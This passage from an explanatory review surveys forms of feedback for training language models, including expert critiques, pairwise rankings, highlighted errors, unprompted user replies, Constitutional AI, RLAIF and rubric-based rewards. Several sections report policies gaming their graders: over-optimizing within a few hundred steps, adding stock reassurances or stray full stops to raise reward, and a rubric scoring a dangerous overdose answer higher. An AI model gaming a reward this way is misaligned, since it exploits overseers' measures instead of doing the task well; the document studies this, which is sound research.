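| How the grader learned | Gap recovered, stories (Qwen3-8B) | Gap recovered, research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in the prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
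| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

In the cheapest version for stories, the grader started with 3,000 critiques and received 1,500 more after every 500 training steps. The first batch had to be large because fine-tuning on a small number of critiques made the grader agree with the expert less than it did before fine-tuning.

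Critiques from later rounds also helped. Ye and Benton used the grader from each round to train a new policy from scratch. The graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader did not. It was based only on critiques of the untrained policy's stories, and after several hundred steps the new policy was writing differently.

Another test left out the expert's scores. The grader read only the written feedback, wrote its own assessment, and then learned to produce that assessment without seeing the feedback. It did as well as a grader that had also seen the scores, again recovering about 80% of the gap. Being able to leave out the scores would be useful, because people often find it hard to say whether a story deserves 62 or 67.

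Training a grader to predict the expert's scores without the critiques did not work. The policy over-optimized against the grader within 200 steps in every round, even though the grader had as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. Each update brought the grader back into line with the expert, but the policy soon learned new ways to raise its score.

This is probably the best evidence that written feedback protects against over-optimization, but the comparison changes two things. The scores-only grader lacked the expert's critiques, and it also output a number directly, as ordinary reward models do, without writing an assessment first. Either difference could explain its failure. A grader that wrote its own reasons but learned only from the expert's scores would have helped separate the two explanations. Ye and Benton also ran this test only on stories.

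They looked for a way to tell in advance whether a grader will hold up. If training makes each text more or less probable in proportion to the advantage that the grader assigns it, the expert's average score changes by roughly

change ≈ η × average of (expert's score × grader's advantage)

where η is the size of the training step. The expert's score should rise as long as the grader and the expert tend to favour the same texts written for the same prompt. In practice this was too optimistic. It usually predicted an increase even while the expert's score was falling, perhaps because a policy can suddenly start to ramble or write incoherently. Measuring the agreement properly also took about a thousand expert samples. It was still useful for choosing between graders of the same kind.

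### What the savings are worth

No person took part in these experiments. Ye and Benton found that their expert's scores for the same text varied by four or five points, but human experts also get tired and differ from each other in taste. The model that wrote the critiques also evaluated the final texts, so a grader could succeed by learning that model's particular preferences. The results cover two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and runs on identical data could differ considerably.

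Even with twenty times fewer critiques than direct training needs, people would have to write roughly 7,500 critiques of stories, which is a lot to ask. A person needs about four minutes to read 1,000 words of fiction and, at 15 words a minute, another 20 to write a 300-word critique, so the work would take 3,000 hours. At the $125 an hour assumed for some of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, that would cost $375,000. Training would also have to wait for 600 hours of expert work on each batch of 1,500 critiques, although several people could share it.

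The savings are relative to a policy that learns directly from an expert's score for every text it writes. Nobody would train a model this way with human experts, and standard RLHF exists largely to avoid it. Ye and Benton did not test an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons, so their "20 times fewer" does not mean one critique can replace 20 comparisons.

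## Shorter forms of human feedback

Labellers can give feedback that is more detailed than a single click but shorter than a 300-word critique. They can rank several answers, record how much better one is than another, highlight a faulty passage or rewrite it themselves. Users also comment on answers without being asked. All of these take less effort than a long critique and leave out some of what it would contain.

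### Why comparisons became the default

Judging an answer usually takes much less time than writing one. People took about 15 minutes to write each answer for ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need paragraph-length answers. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), labellers took about six minutes to compare all six pairs of four model answers to such a question. They didn't have to know what a perfect answer looks like, because they only had to choose the better answer in each pair. Lambert points out that a model can learn even from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

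A developer could ask labellers to rate each answer, say from 1 to 7, but people use such scales differently. Suppose a strict labeller would give answer A a 4 and answer B a 3, while a generous one would give them 7 and 6. If the strict labeller rates only A and the generous one rates only B, B looks better by two points. Both labellers would choose A if asked to compare the answers. The Bradley-Terry loss suits comparisons because it depends only on the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. InstructGPT's labellers also rated answers from 1 to 7, but Ouyang and colleagues used those ratings to evaluate models and trained the reward model on rankings.

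Reward models trained on one group's choices also work fairly well for other labellers. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 69.6% of the remaining group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had learned from. But all the labellers came from a team of about 40 who had passed the same screening test, so the general public might agree with them less.

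A choice between two answers doesn't show where the rejected one went wrong or why. It also tells us little when the answers are nearly the same, as in Lambert's example of being asked in ChatGPT to choose between two answers with very similar content.

### Ranking several answers

A labeller who ranks K answers to one prompt provides a choice for every pair among them:

pairs = K (K − 1) / 2

Ranking four answers to a prompt gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. To rank nine answers, the labeller reads the prompt and each answer once, whereas making the 36 comparisons separately would require reading 72 answers. With four to nine answers each, InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts could yield between 198,000 and 1.19 million comparisons.

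However, 36 pairs from one ranking are worth much less than 36 separate judgements. They all come from one person reading one prompt, and the order of some pairs follows from others. Each answer also appears in eight pairs, so if a labeller believes a confident but false answer and ranks it first instead of last, that one mistake reverses all eight.

Ouyang and colleagues found that ignoring this harmed training. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model could update its weights on the same answer up to eight times in a single pass through the data, and it overfitted, meaning that it learned the training examples too closely to judge new ones well. They then used all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step and averaged their losses:

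loss for one prompt = −average of log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse)) over its pairs

Averaging gives a prompt with nine answers no more weight than one with four. The reward model also processes each answer once instead of eight times, which saves computation. It no longer overfitted, and its accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably.

### Recording the strength of a preference

A ranking doesn't distinguish a narrow win from a clear one, so many developers also ask labellers how much better the preferred answer is. Lambert describes a five-point scale, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which rules out ties. Giving this rating adds almost nothing to the labeller's work.

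Developers often discard the strength of a preference. Anthropic's early work on RLHF, for example, used the eight-point scale but reduced each response to a plain choice before training the reward model. Others use the strength as a margin in the loss, as Ye and colleagues did in their work on synthetic critiques. This brings back part of the problem with ratings, since one labeller's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". A strong preference also suggests that the rejected answer has a serious fault but doesn't identify it.

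### Marking the faulty passage

To test whether it helps to know where a fault is, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to avoid toxic text. Google's Perspective service provided the toxicity scores, from 0 to 1. In one version, the policy received 1 minus the toxicity of the complete text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence for the change in toxicity:

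reward for a sentence = toxicity before it − toxicity after it

Suppose the toxicity is 0.1 after the first sentence and 0.6 after both the second and the third. The reward for the complete text is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which doesn't identify the bad sentence. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0, so the second sentence receives the largest penalty. If an empty text has a toxicity of 0, the sentence rewards always add up to the reward for the complete text minus 1. Both versions therefore rank texts the same way and differ only in when the reward arrives.

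Wu and colleagues generated four texts per prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score from each group. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward for the complete text, and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, so locating the toxicity helped even though each text had few sentences.

Labellers marked errors in answers to ASQA questions, using supplied passages as the source. They looked for three types of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable facts; and missing information. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false fact.

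Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 after each part of a sentence, the factual model does the same after each full sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. They weighted the relevance rewards by 0.3, the factual rewards by 0.5 and the completeness score by 0.3. In the Moon answer, a relevant and correct sentence with only one part would earn 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The sentence about the Earth's shadow, which is relevant but false, would earn 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

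Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it costs no more. But labellers marked errors in only one answer per question, while those comparing answers read four. Some of the marking time may have gone into correcting the answer, which Wu and colleagues also asked labellers to do.

Labellers evaluated the trained policies on 200 questions. The policy trained on marked errors made fewer errors than the one trained on comparisons, and its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. When labellers judged overall quality, they preferred it for 61 questions (30.5%) and the other policy for 49 (24.5%), and rated the rest as ties. This difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison-based reward model was also weak, predicting only 57.2% of choices correctly, so a better one might have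 closed the gap.

Separate reward models let a developer adjust the balance between qualities. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers almost 50% longer, more complete and more factual, but they included more irrelevant text. Without the factual reward, the policy tended to ignore the passages and make things up. But a developer has to define suitable error types for each task, and the types for answering questions would be of little use for judging a poem.

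### From highlights to revisions

In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, labellers highlighted passages and ticked reasons, which took only 9% more time than choosing between answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then received the source, its own answer and the labeller's feedback, and improved its answer by fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each version and the one before it formed a preference pair, so 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs. The highlights averaged about 80 words, so the labellers often marked whole sentences or paragraphs.

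Human judges then compared answers from the trained models, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. Training on the revisions gave a rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for training on the labellers' choices, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from just over 50% to about 81%, because there were only 263 comparisons spread over seven models. Training on the revisions still led, with a rating of 1620, when both methods used 277 pairs, so having more pairs explains little of the difference. However, the two methods started from different models, because the model trained on revisions had first learned to imitate the final versions before learning from the pairs, though this step alone did not improve its rating.

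*Text2Grad* (2025) describes a way to get highlights from ordinary critiques. The method matches each phrase of a critique to the passage it refers to and turns the match into a reward for that passage. Its reward model learns both to write critiques and to predict these rewards. A labeller could then write "the Earth's shadow does not cause the crescent" without marking anything, but they would have to write critiques again.

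### Edits without reasons

A labeller can correct a fault instead of describing it. A developer can then fine-tune the policy on the edited answer, or use the original as the rejected answer and the edit as the chosen one. Comparing the two versions word by word also shows where the labeller made changes.

An edit does not show why the labeller made it. If someone deletes a sentence about the Earth's shadow, they may have thought it was false or irrelevant, or that the answer was too long. A model trained on that edit could learn to write shorter answers instead of correct ones. Editors may also change wording that was fine to suit their own taste. In HelpSteer3, some editors did this even though they had critiques to follow.

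CH-Wang and colleagues say that editing often places a high cognitive load on people and is hard to scale, so they left the rewriting to a model. Training on pairs of nearly identical texts can also cause problems. When the researchers used direct preference optimization on their step-by-step revisions, the model sometimes broke down completely, so they switched to a variant designed for such pairs.

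### Feedback that nobody asked for

Users often react to an answer in their next message. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) studied chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 models. One author read 300 conversations in which the user had written more than once. Of the 223 that remained after offensive and non-English chats were removed, 77 (about a third) contained explicit feedback. The abstract gives a lower figure of about 30%.

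Even among users who give feedback, few write anything close to a critique. These 77 conversations contained 101 pieces of feedback. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37, asked for clarification in 24, pointed out an error and corrected it in 18, and pointed out an error without correcting it in 13. The other nine were positive.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to search all one million conversations and extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from 115,312 of them. Only about 12% of the conversations yielded feedback, because two thirds were too short to contain any. In the conversations the researchers had checked by hand, 43% of the model's extractions were correct, and it found 58% of the feedback. At that rate, about 75,000 of the extracted pieces are genuine, although the researchers consider many of the errors debatable.

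Researchers fine-tuned three models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the original models' in 69% to 81.5% of cases, depending on the model. But the original models had never learned to chat, so almost any examples of conversation might have helped them. When the researchers trained the largest model on random chats instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers. The praise itself added little. Adding complaints, with a training method that does not need pairs of answers, raised the figure to 79%.

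Complaints also contain more information than whether the user was satisfied. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the new answers. With chats from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models, using the complaints raised Mistral-7B's score on the short questions of MT-Bench from 5.77 to 6.32, but lowered its score on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already spell out what they want in such requests, and that learning to guess at unstated wishes makes a model follow the requests less closely.

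### Learning from a reply word by word

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on the reply without writing a new answer. The method is self-distillation, with the user's reply in place of a critique. For a conversation x, an answer y and the user's reply o, the signal for each token is

signal = log π(token | x, o, answer so far) − log π(token | x, answer so far)

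In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that they had asked for only one word. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 before the complaint and 0.03 after it. The training signal is then log(0.03 / 0.6), or about −3, which makes the comma less probable. If the user had instead followed up with an unrelated question, the probabilities would hardly change and the signal would be close to zero. Comparing the probabilities therefore identifies the words at fault without anyone having to highlight them.

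Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat filtered for signs of feedback. The model's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval. Its scores for mathematics, coding, creative writing and general knowledge also rose slightly. The gains were smaller with unfiltered conversations, and the score for mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Imitating the answers in the conversations cannot explain the gains, because training the smaller Qwen3-4B to do this halved its AlpacaEval score.

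### Politeness, flattery and privacy

What one user wants may be wrong for others. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model split each user reply into parts and sort them. A factual correction is a requirement that every good answer must meet, so the model learns it as default behaviour. A request for a kitchen analogy is a preference that suits some requests, so a separate component learns when to apply it. A request for an unrelated poem is not feedback on the answer, so the model learns nothing from it. The method depends on correct sorting, because a preference mistaken for a requirement would change everyone's answers.

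Users can also be polite about failures. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models complete tasks for simulated users and train every night on the attempts that seemed to please them. One version of the software that read the users' reactions counted polite thanks as success, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night of training. With a version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, four of five runs stayed close to runs trained on true outcomes for the first two weeks. By day 60 they had fallen to the level of a model that judges its own work, apparently because there were too few training examples.

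In another test, the customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. The software classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of what the model learned came from failures that the customers had thanked it for. Real users are in the same position when they thank a model for a wrong answer they can't check.

Users may also thank a model for flattering them. Lambert lists flattery among the biases in preference data and asks whether someone other than the prompt's writer should compare the answers. A developer can arrange this with paid labellers, but a user's reply always comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Liu and colleagues also found users praising models for answering harmful requests that the models should have refused. Training a policy to earn such praise would make it less safe.

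The users whose conversations are available may not be typical either. Many in LMSYS-Chat-1M came to a website to test and compare models, and those in WildChat got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. Most of the feedback is negative, perhaps because complaining can get the user a better answer.

Conversations also contain private information. Ouyang and colleagues repeatedly notified customers that their prompts might be used for training, excluded data from customers' finished products and removed personal details. Personal details are harder to remove from replies, because the detail can be the correction itself, as in "No, my daughter is six and allergic to nuts." Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent, and warn that if a model learns from its users, they could deliberately steer it towards unsafe behaviour.

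The table compares these forms with written critiques. The last column shows how much text is added to the prompt and answer if the feedback goes into the model's context window. The figures for highlights and user replies are rough estimates.

| Form of feedback | Labeller's effort | Flaw located? | Reason given? | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, or thumbs up or down | Read one answer and click | No | No | About 1 |
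| Pairwise comparison | Read two answers and choose | No | No | About 1 |
| Ranking of K answers | Read K answers and put them in order | No | No | A few |
| Comparison with strength | Read two answers, choose and mark a scale | No | No | A few |
| Highlights by error type | Read closely, mark passages and pick a type | Yes | Only the type | 10 to 20 per highlight, more if it quotes the passage |
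| Direct edit | Read closely and rewrite the faulty parts | Yes, by comparing versions | No | The length of the edited answer |
| Unprompted user reply | None | Sometimes | Sometimes | About 10 to 50 |
| Short critique (15 words) | Read closely and write a sentence | Usually | Usually | About 20 |
| Long critique (300 words) | Read closely and write several paragraphs | Yes | Yes | About 400 |

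## Feedback written by AI in place of humans

AI feedback means judgements or critiques written by a model instead of a person. A 300-word critique costs $5 if the labeller writes 15 words a minute and earns $15 an hour. GPT-6 Astra can write a critique of the same length, about 400 tokens, for two cents. This removes most of the cost of long critiques, but leaves the question of whether the model's judgement is good enough to train on.

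### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used AI feedback to make an Anthropic chat model less harmful. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them instead of collecting human labels about harm.

The first stage starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not careful. It receives a prompt designed to provoke a bad answer, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and recommends an app. It then receives a fixed instruction to explain how its answer is harmful, and writes a critique saying that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. After a second instruction to rewrite the answer, it advises against hacking. The model revises its answer four times, each time under a principle drawn at random. Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts and fine-tuned a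 model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers. As in ILF, the model trains on the prompt and the revision without the critique.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model reads both answers and one of the principles, and gives a probability p that answer A is better. The reward model learns from this probability instead of a plain choice:

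loss = −p log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

If p is 0.8, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. If the label is simply a choice of A, p is 1, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF.

AI feedback replaced human labels only for judging harm. People still wrote the principles, the sample critiques in the model's instructions and 42,496 of the provoking prompts, from which a model generated the rest. Human comparisons also trained the original helpful model. The reward model learned from 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, all made by people, and 182,831 comparisons about harm, made by AI.

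Labellers found the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels about harm. However, the two models had learned different standards. The labellers who produced the older human labels had often preferred evasive refusals, while those who tested the final models were told to prefer answers that explained the objection. This change in standard probably accounts for some of the difference in the results. An advantage of AI feedback is that a developer can adopt a new standard by rewriting a principle instead of buying new labels.

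Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence for written principles and AI comparisons than for AI critiques. The researchers kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

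### AI labels compared with human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly compared human and AI labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 using a reward model trained on either people's choices or those of the largest PaLM 2.

For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained on AI labels to its starting point 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When labellers compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Only the third task, harmless dialogue, showed a clear difference. Labellers judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before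 training on either.

The AI labels did this well although they predicted human choices less accurately. On summaries, the reward model trained on them matched 74.2% of people's choices, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. The largest PaLM 2 itself agreed with people on 78% of pairs, which Lee and colleagues compared with the 73% to 77% agreement among people. But they tested the model only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which are presumably easier, so the comparison probably favours the model.

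They put the cost of an AI label at $0.06 and of a human label at $0.67. The first figure assumes 830 tokens of input and 61 of output, at GPT-4's prices in 2023, with every pair judged twice:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.057

The second assumes 304 words of reading at $0.11 per 50 words. Neither includes the cost of training labellers or setting up the model. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the same AI label would cost about 2.3 cents, though a current model might well write more before choosing.

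This experiment is still a standard reference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites it for the view that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. Both tasks use fairly short texts that most readers can judge. Lee and colleagues themselves recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. A 2025 study does cover medicine, but it compares human-written and model-written rubrics rather than labels.

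### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write a separate rubric for each question. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o read the question and a reference answer and listed about seven or eight criteria. It marked each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The policy then wrote 16 answers to the question, and GPT-4o-mini acted as judge, checking every answer against every criterion. As in LongReward, several narrow judgements replace a single overall one. They combine into a score between 0 and 1, which GRPO uses as the reward:

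score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One published rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. In the reference answer, the full correction is 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the recommended starting dose is about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose answer A shows the calculation and recommends giving all 780 at once, while answer B recommends 150 and explains the risk but doesn't show the calculation.

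| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the test result as severe | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring the risk | 0.9 | No | Yes |
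| Score | 5.3 in total | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The dangerous answer scores slightly higher, so training would favour it. A strict judge might deny A credit for its working, because the full criterion also mentions adjusting the dose for safety. A's score would then fall to 0.38, so the ranking depends on how the judge reads that criterion. Gunjal and colleagues' second version of the method gives the judge the whole rubric and has it assign a single score from 1 to 10, so it can treat the overdose as decisive. This version gave the best results overall, though fixed weights are easier to inspect.

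All 16 answers share one rubric, whereas a critic would have to write 16 critiques. But the model writes the rubric before it sees the answers, so if an answer gave the right dose but invented a drug interaction, none of the seven criteria would cover the error. A critic reading that answer could object to the error and suggest a correction.

Pitfall criteria are meant to predict a model's typical mistakes. In one test, the score was 37.2% with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that predicting these mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. Ye and Benton avoided this problem by basing their rubrics on an expert's critiques of actual texts. Using one general list of criteria for every question would save more work, but it gave worse results than separate rubrics because it missed what each question required.

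The comparison of human and AI rubrics used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which doctors wrote criteria. The policy trained on about 3,500 of these conversations, and the table shows its score on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used to give the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Its own opinion, from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
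| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model's rubrics did about as well as the doctors' only when the model wrote them from a reference answer. Rubrics it wrote without one were hardly better than giving the judge the reference answer and no rubric. A model can turn reference answers into criteria, but someone with the right knowledge still has to supply the answers.

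Rubrics can also help when a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one project that used automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions. The combination worked better than either alone. Another project in the survey used rubrics to penalise unsound steps in mathematics that a reward based only on the final answer would not have penalised.

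### Critics that learn from the refinements

A developer can train a critic model to comment on particular answers, but then needs a way to tell good critiques from bad ones without asking people. One solution is to give each critique to a model and check whether it helps the model improve the answer.

In RL4F, Akyürek and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters to criticise the answers of GPT-3, which was more than 200 times larger and which they left unchanged. They first trained the critic to imitate existing critiques. They then trained it with PPO, using a reward based on how closely GPT-3's revised answer matched a reference answer.

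One task was to plan everyday activities, where a useful critique might point out that you have to open the soap dispenser before filling it. On a 100-point measure of shared words, GPT-3's plans scored 15.8 when it was only told to improve them, 19.4 with a critic trained only to imitate, 22.1 with RL4F, and 40.7 with human critiques. For summaries, RL4F raised the score from 54.3 to 55.1, compared with 58.3 for human critiques. In both tasks, RL4F gave at most about a quarter of the benefit of human critiques.

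The third task was sorting words alphabetically. The critic trained by imitation had learned from artificial mistakes that were unlike GPT-3's own, and its advice lowered the share of correct lists from 63.7% to 38.9%. Rewarding the critic for useful critiques raised the share to 66.1%, but telling GPT-3 to improve its answer, with no critique, achieved 65.9%.

RL4F needs a reference answer for each example. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* introduced a method called RCO (Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization) that uses a judge model instead. The original model writes five refinements from each critique, and the judge compares each one with the first answer:

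usefulness = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

A refinement scores 1 if it is better, 0.5 if it is equally good and 0 if it is worse. If three are better, one is equal and one is worse, the critique's usefulness is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. Training then aims for a critic p* that writes useful critiques more often than the original critic p:

p*(critique) ∝ p(critique) × exp(usefulness / β)

With β = 0.2, for example, a critique with a usefulness of 0.9 should gain a factor of e², or about 7.4, over one with a usefulness of 0.5.

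The researchers generated four critiques per answer and had the judge compare every pair in both orders, which mak 40 judgements per answer. Each critic was trained on 8,000 answers, which required 320,000 judgements. At ten seconds each, people would need almost 900 hours to make them.

The next table shows the results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 critic, averaged over five models that revised their own answers. These tasks have known solutions or tests, so the scores don't depend on a judge's preferences.

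| How the models revised their answers | MATH | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MBPP (short programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 17.1% | 42.1% | 35.8% |
| Revision without a critique | 22.9% | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| Untrained critic | 25.4% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Critic trained on which critiques the judge preferred | 21.9% | 60.8% | 39.0% |
| RCO | 32.3% | 71.0% | 41.1% |

RCO did much better in mathematics than training on the judge's preferences between critiques. Human evaluators said the preference-trained critic's critiques were often thorough but tended to make vague suggestions. People's own preferences between critiques were not a reliable guide to which ones led to better refinements either. On 40 general questions, evaluators preferred RCO's critiques to the untrained critic's by 42.5% to 22.5%, but preferred the refinements based on the untrained critic's critiques by 42.5% to 37.5%.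 The sample is small, but the result is a reason to test critiques by the refinements they lead to.

As in the *DeepCritic* experiments, some of the gain in mathematics may come from critiques that gave away the solution, because RCO rewards those as much as a good diagnosis.

### Errors that judge and policy share

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as the reverse. If three labellers are each right 75% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. Asking one model three times helps much less if it makes the same mistake each time. When Lee and colleagues averaged PaLM 2's verdicts over 16 written explanations, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. They suspect the added randomness produced worse explanations,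 so the drop does not directly measure shared errors.

The judge and the policy are most likely to share errors when they are the same model or closely related models. If both have learned that the Earth's shadow causes the crescent Moon, the judge will approve the false paragraph, and its critique will not correct the error.

A model can still learn from its own judgements. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge was an exact copy of the policy before training, and labellers preferred the trained policy's dialogue to the original's 66% of the time. This may be because recognising a better answer is easier than writing one. But labellers gave only overall preferences, so the result doesn't show whether training reduced the mistakes that the judge and policy shared.

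Adding human labels is an obvious remedy, but it has had mixed results so far. The GRAPE paper describes Hybrid RLAIF, which combines human and AI feedback to keep answers helpful. Li and others developed it in 2024 after finding that AI feedback made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct. When Lee and colleagues combined human and AI labels for summarization, labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, no better than the 74% for human labels alone. They had not tried using far more AI labels than human ones, or starting with AI labels and finishing with human ones.

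The evidence is better for giving the judge information that the policy lacks. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a reference answer raised the HealthBench score by 7.8 points even without a rubric. In the work on RM-NLHF, human critiques similarly helped GPT-5 mini recognise flawed critiques.

### Position, length and familiar text

AI judges can also be swayed by things that have nothing to do with quality. Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 each pair of summaries in both orders. The largest version chose the same position both times, whatever was in it, for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. Their remedy was to average the two verdicts. If a judge gives the first summary a probability of 0.9 in either order, the average for each summary is

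(0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5

This removes the bias, but the label no longer indicates which summary is better. A small judge can therefore produce many labels that are almost useless for training the reward model.

Length is harder to deal with because people favour longer summaries too. Summaries averaged 132 characters before training, 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that, for summaries of equal length, the win rates over the starting model would fall from 73% to 61% for human labels and from 71% to 59% for AI labels. Length thus accounts for more than half of each policy's lead over an even 50%, but AI labels were hardly worse than human ones in this respect. The adjustment corrects the measurement but does not shorten the summaries the policies write. The researchers suggest adding a term to the training loss that encourages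 summaries of similar length.

A judge might also favour text that resembles its own. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge and the policy both belonged to the PaLM 2 family, so this preference could have inflated the rewards. It cannot have done much harm overall, because people evaluated the final answers and liked them as much as those from a model trained on human labels. An experiment in which a model also grades the final answers lacks this check.

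### Policies that learn to please the judge

Training against an AI judge can lead to over-optimization, just as training against human labels can. When Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it became overly harsh and added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to prompts meant to provoke it.

Bai and colleagues tried several remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and drew a principle at random for each comparison so that the policy could not exploit the wording of one. They also limited the probabilities used as labels to between 40% and 60%, because a judge that reasons in writing before it chooses tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. At 60%, the reward model is trained toward a score difference of only log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4, so the policy has less to gain from an extreme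 answer. They reported better answers, but mostly judged this by reading samples and did not measure how much each change helped.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on either human or AI labels often ended their summaries with extra full stops or spaces, possibly because these raised the reward. A program removed them before labellers saw the summaries, which kept the evaluation fair but did not correct the reward.

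Such habits are easy to miss when the same model gives the rewards and grades the final test. GPT-4o-mini did both in *Rubrics as Rewards*, so part of the gain on HealthBench may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts. The doctors' criteria limit this effect. The method also raised scores on GPQA, whose multiple-choice questions have known answers, by up to 7% relative to training on the judge's unaided opinion. That is much less than the 31% relative gain on HealthBench, though the two tests differ in many other ways.

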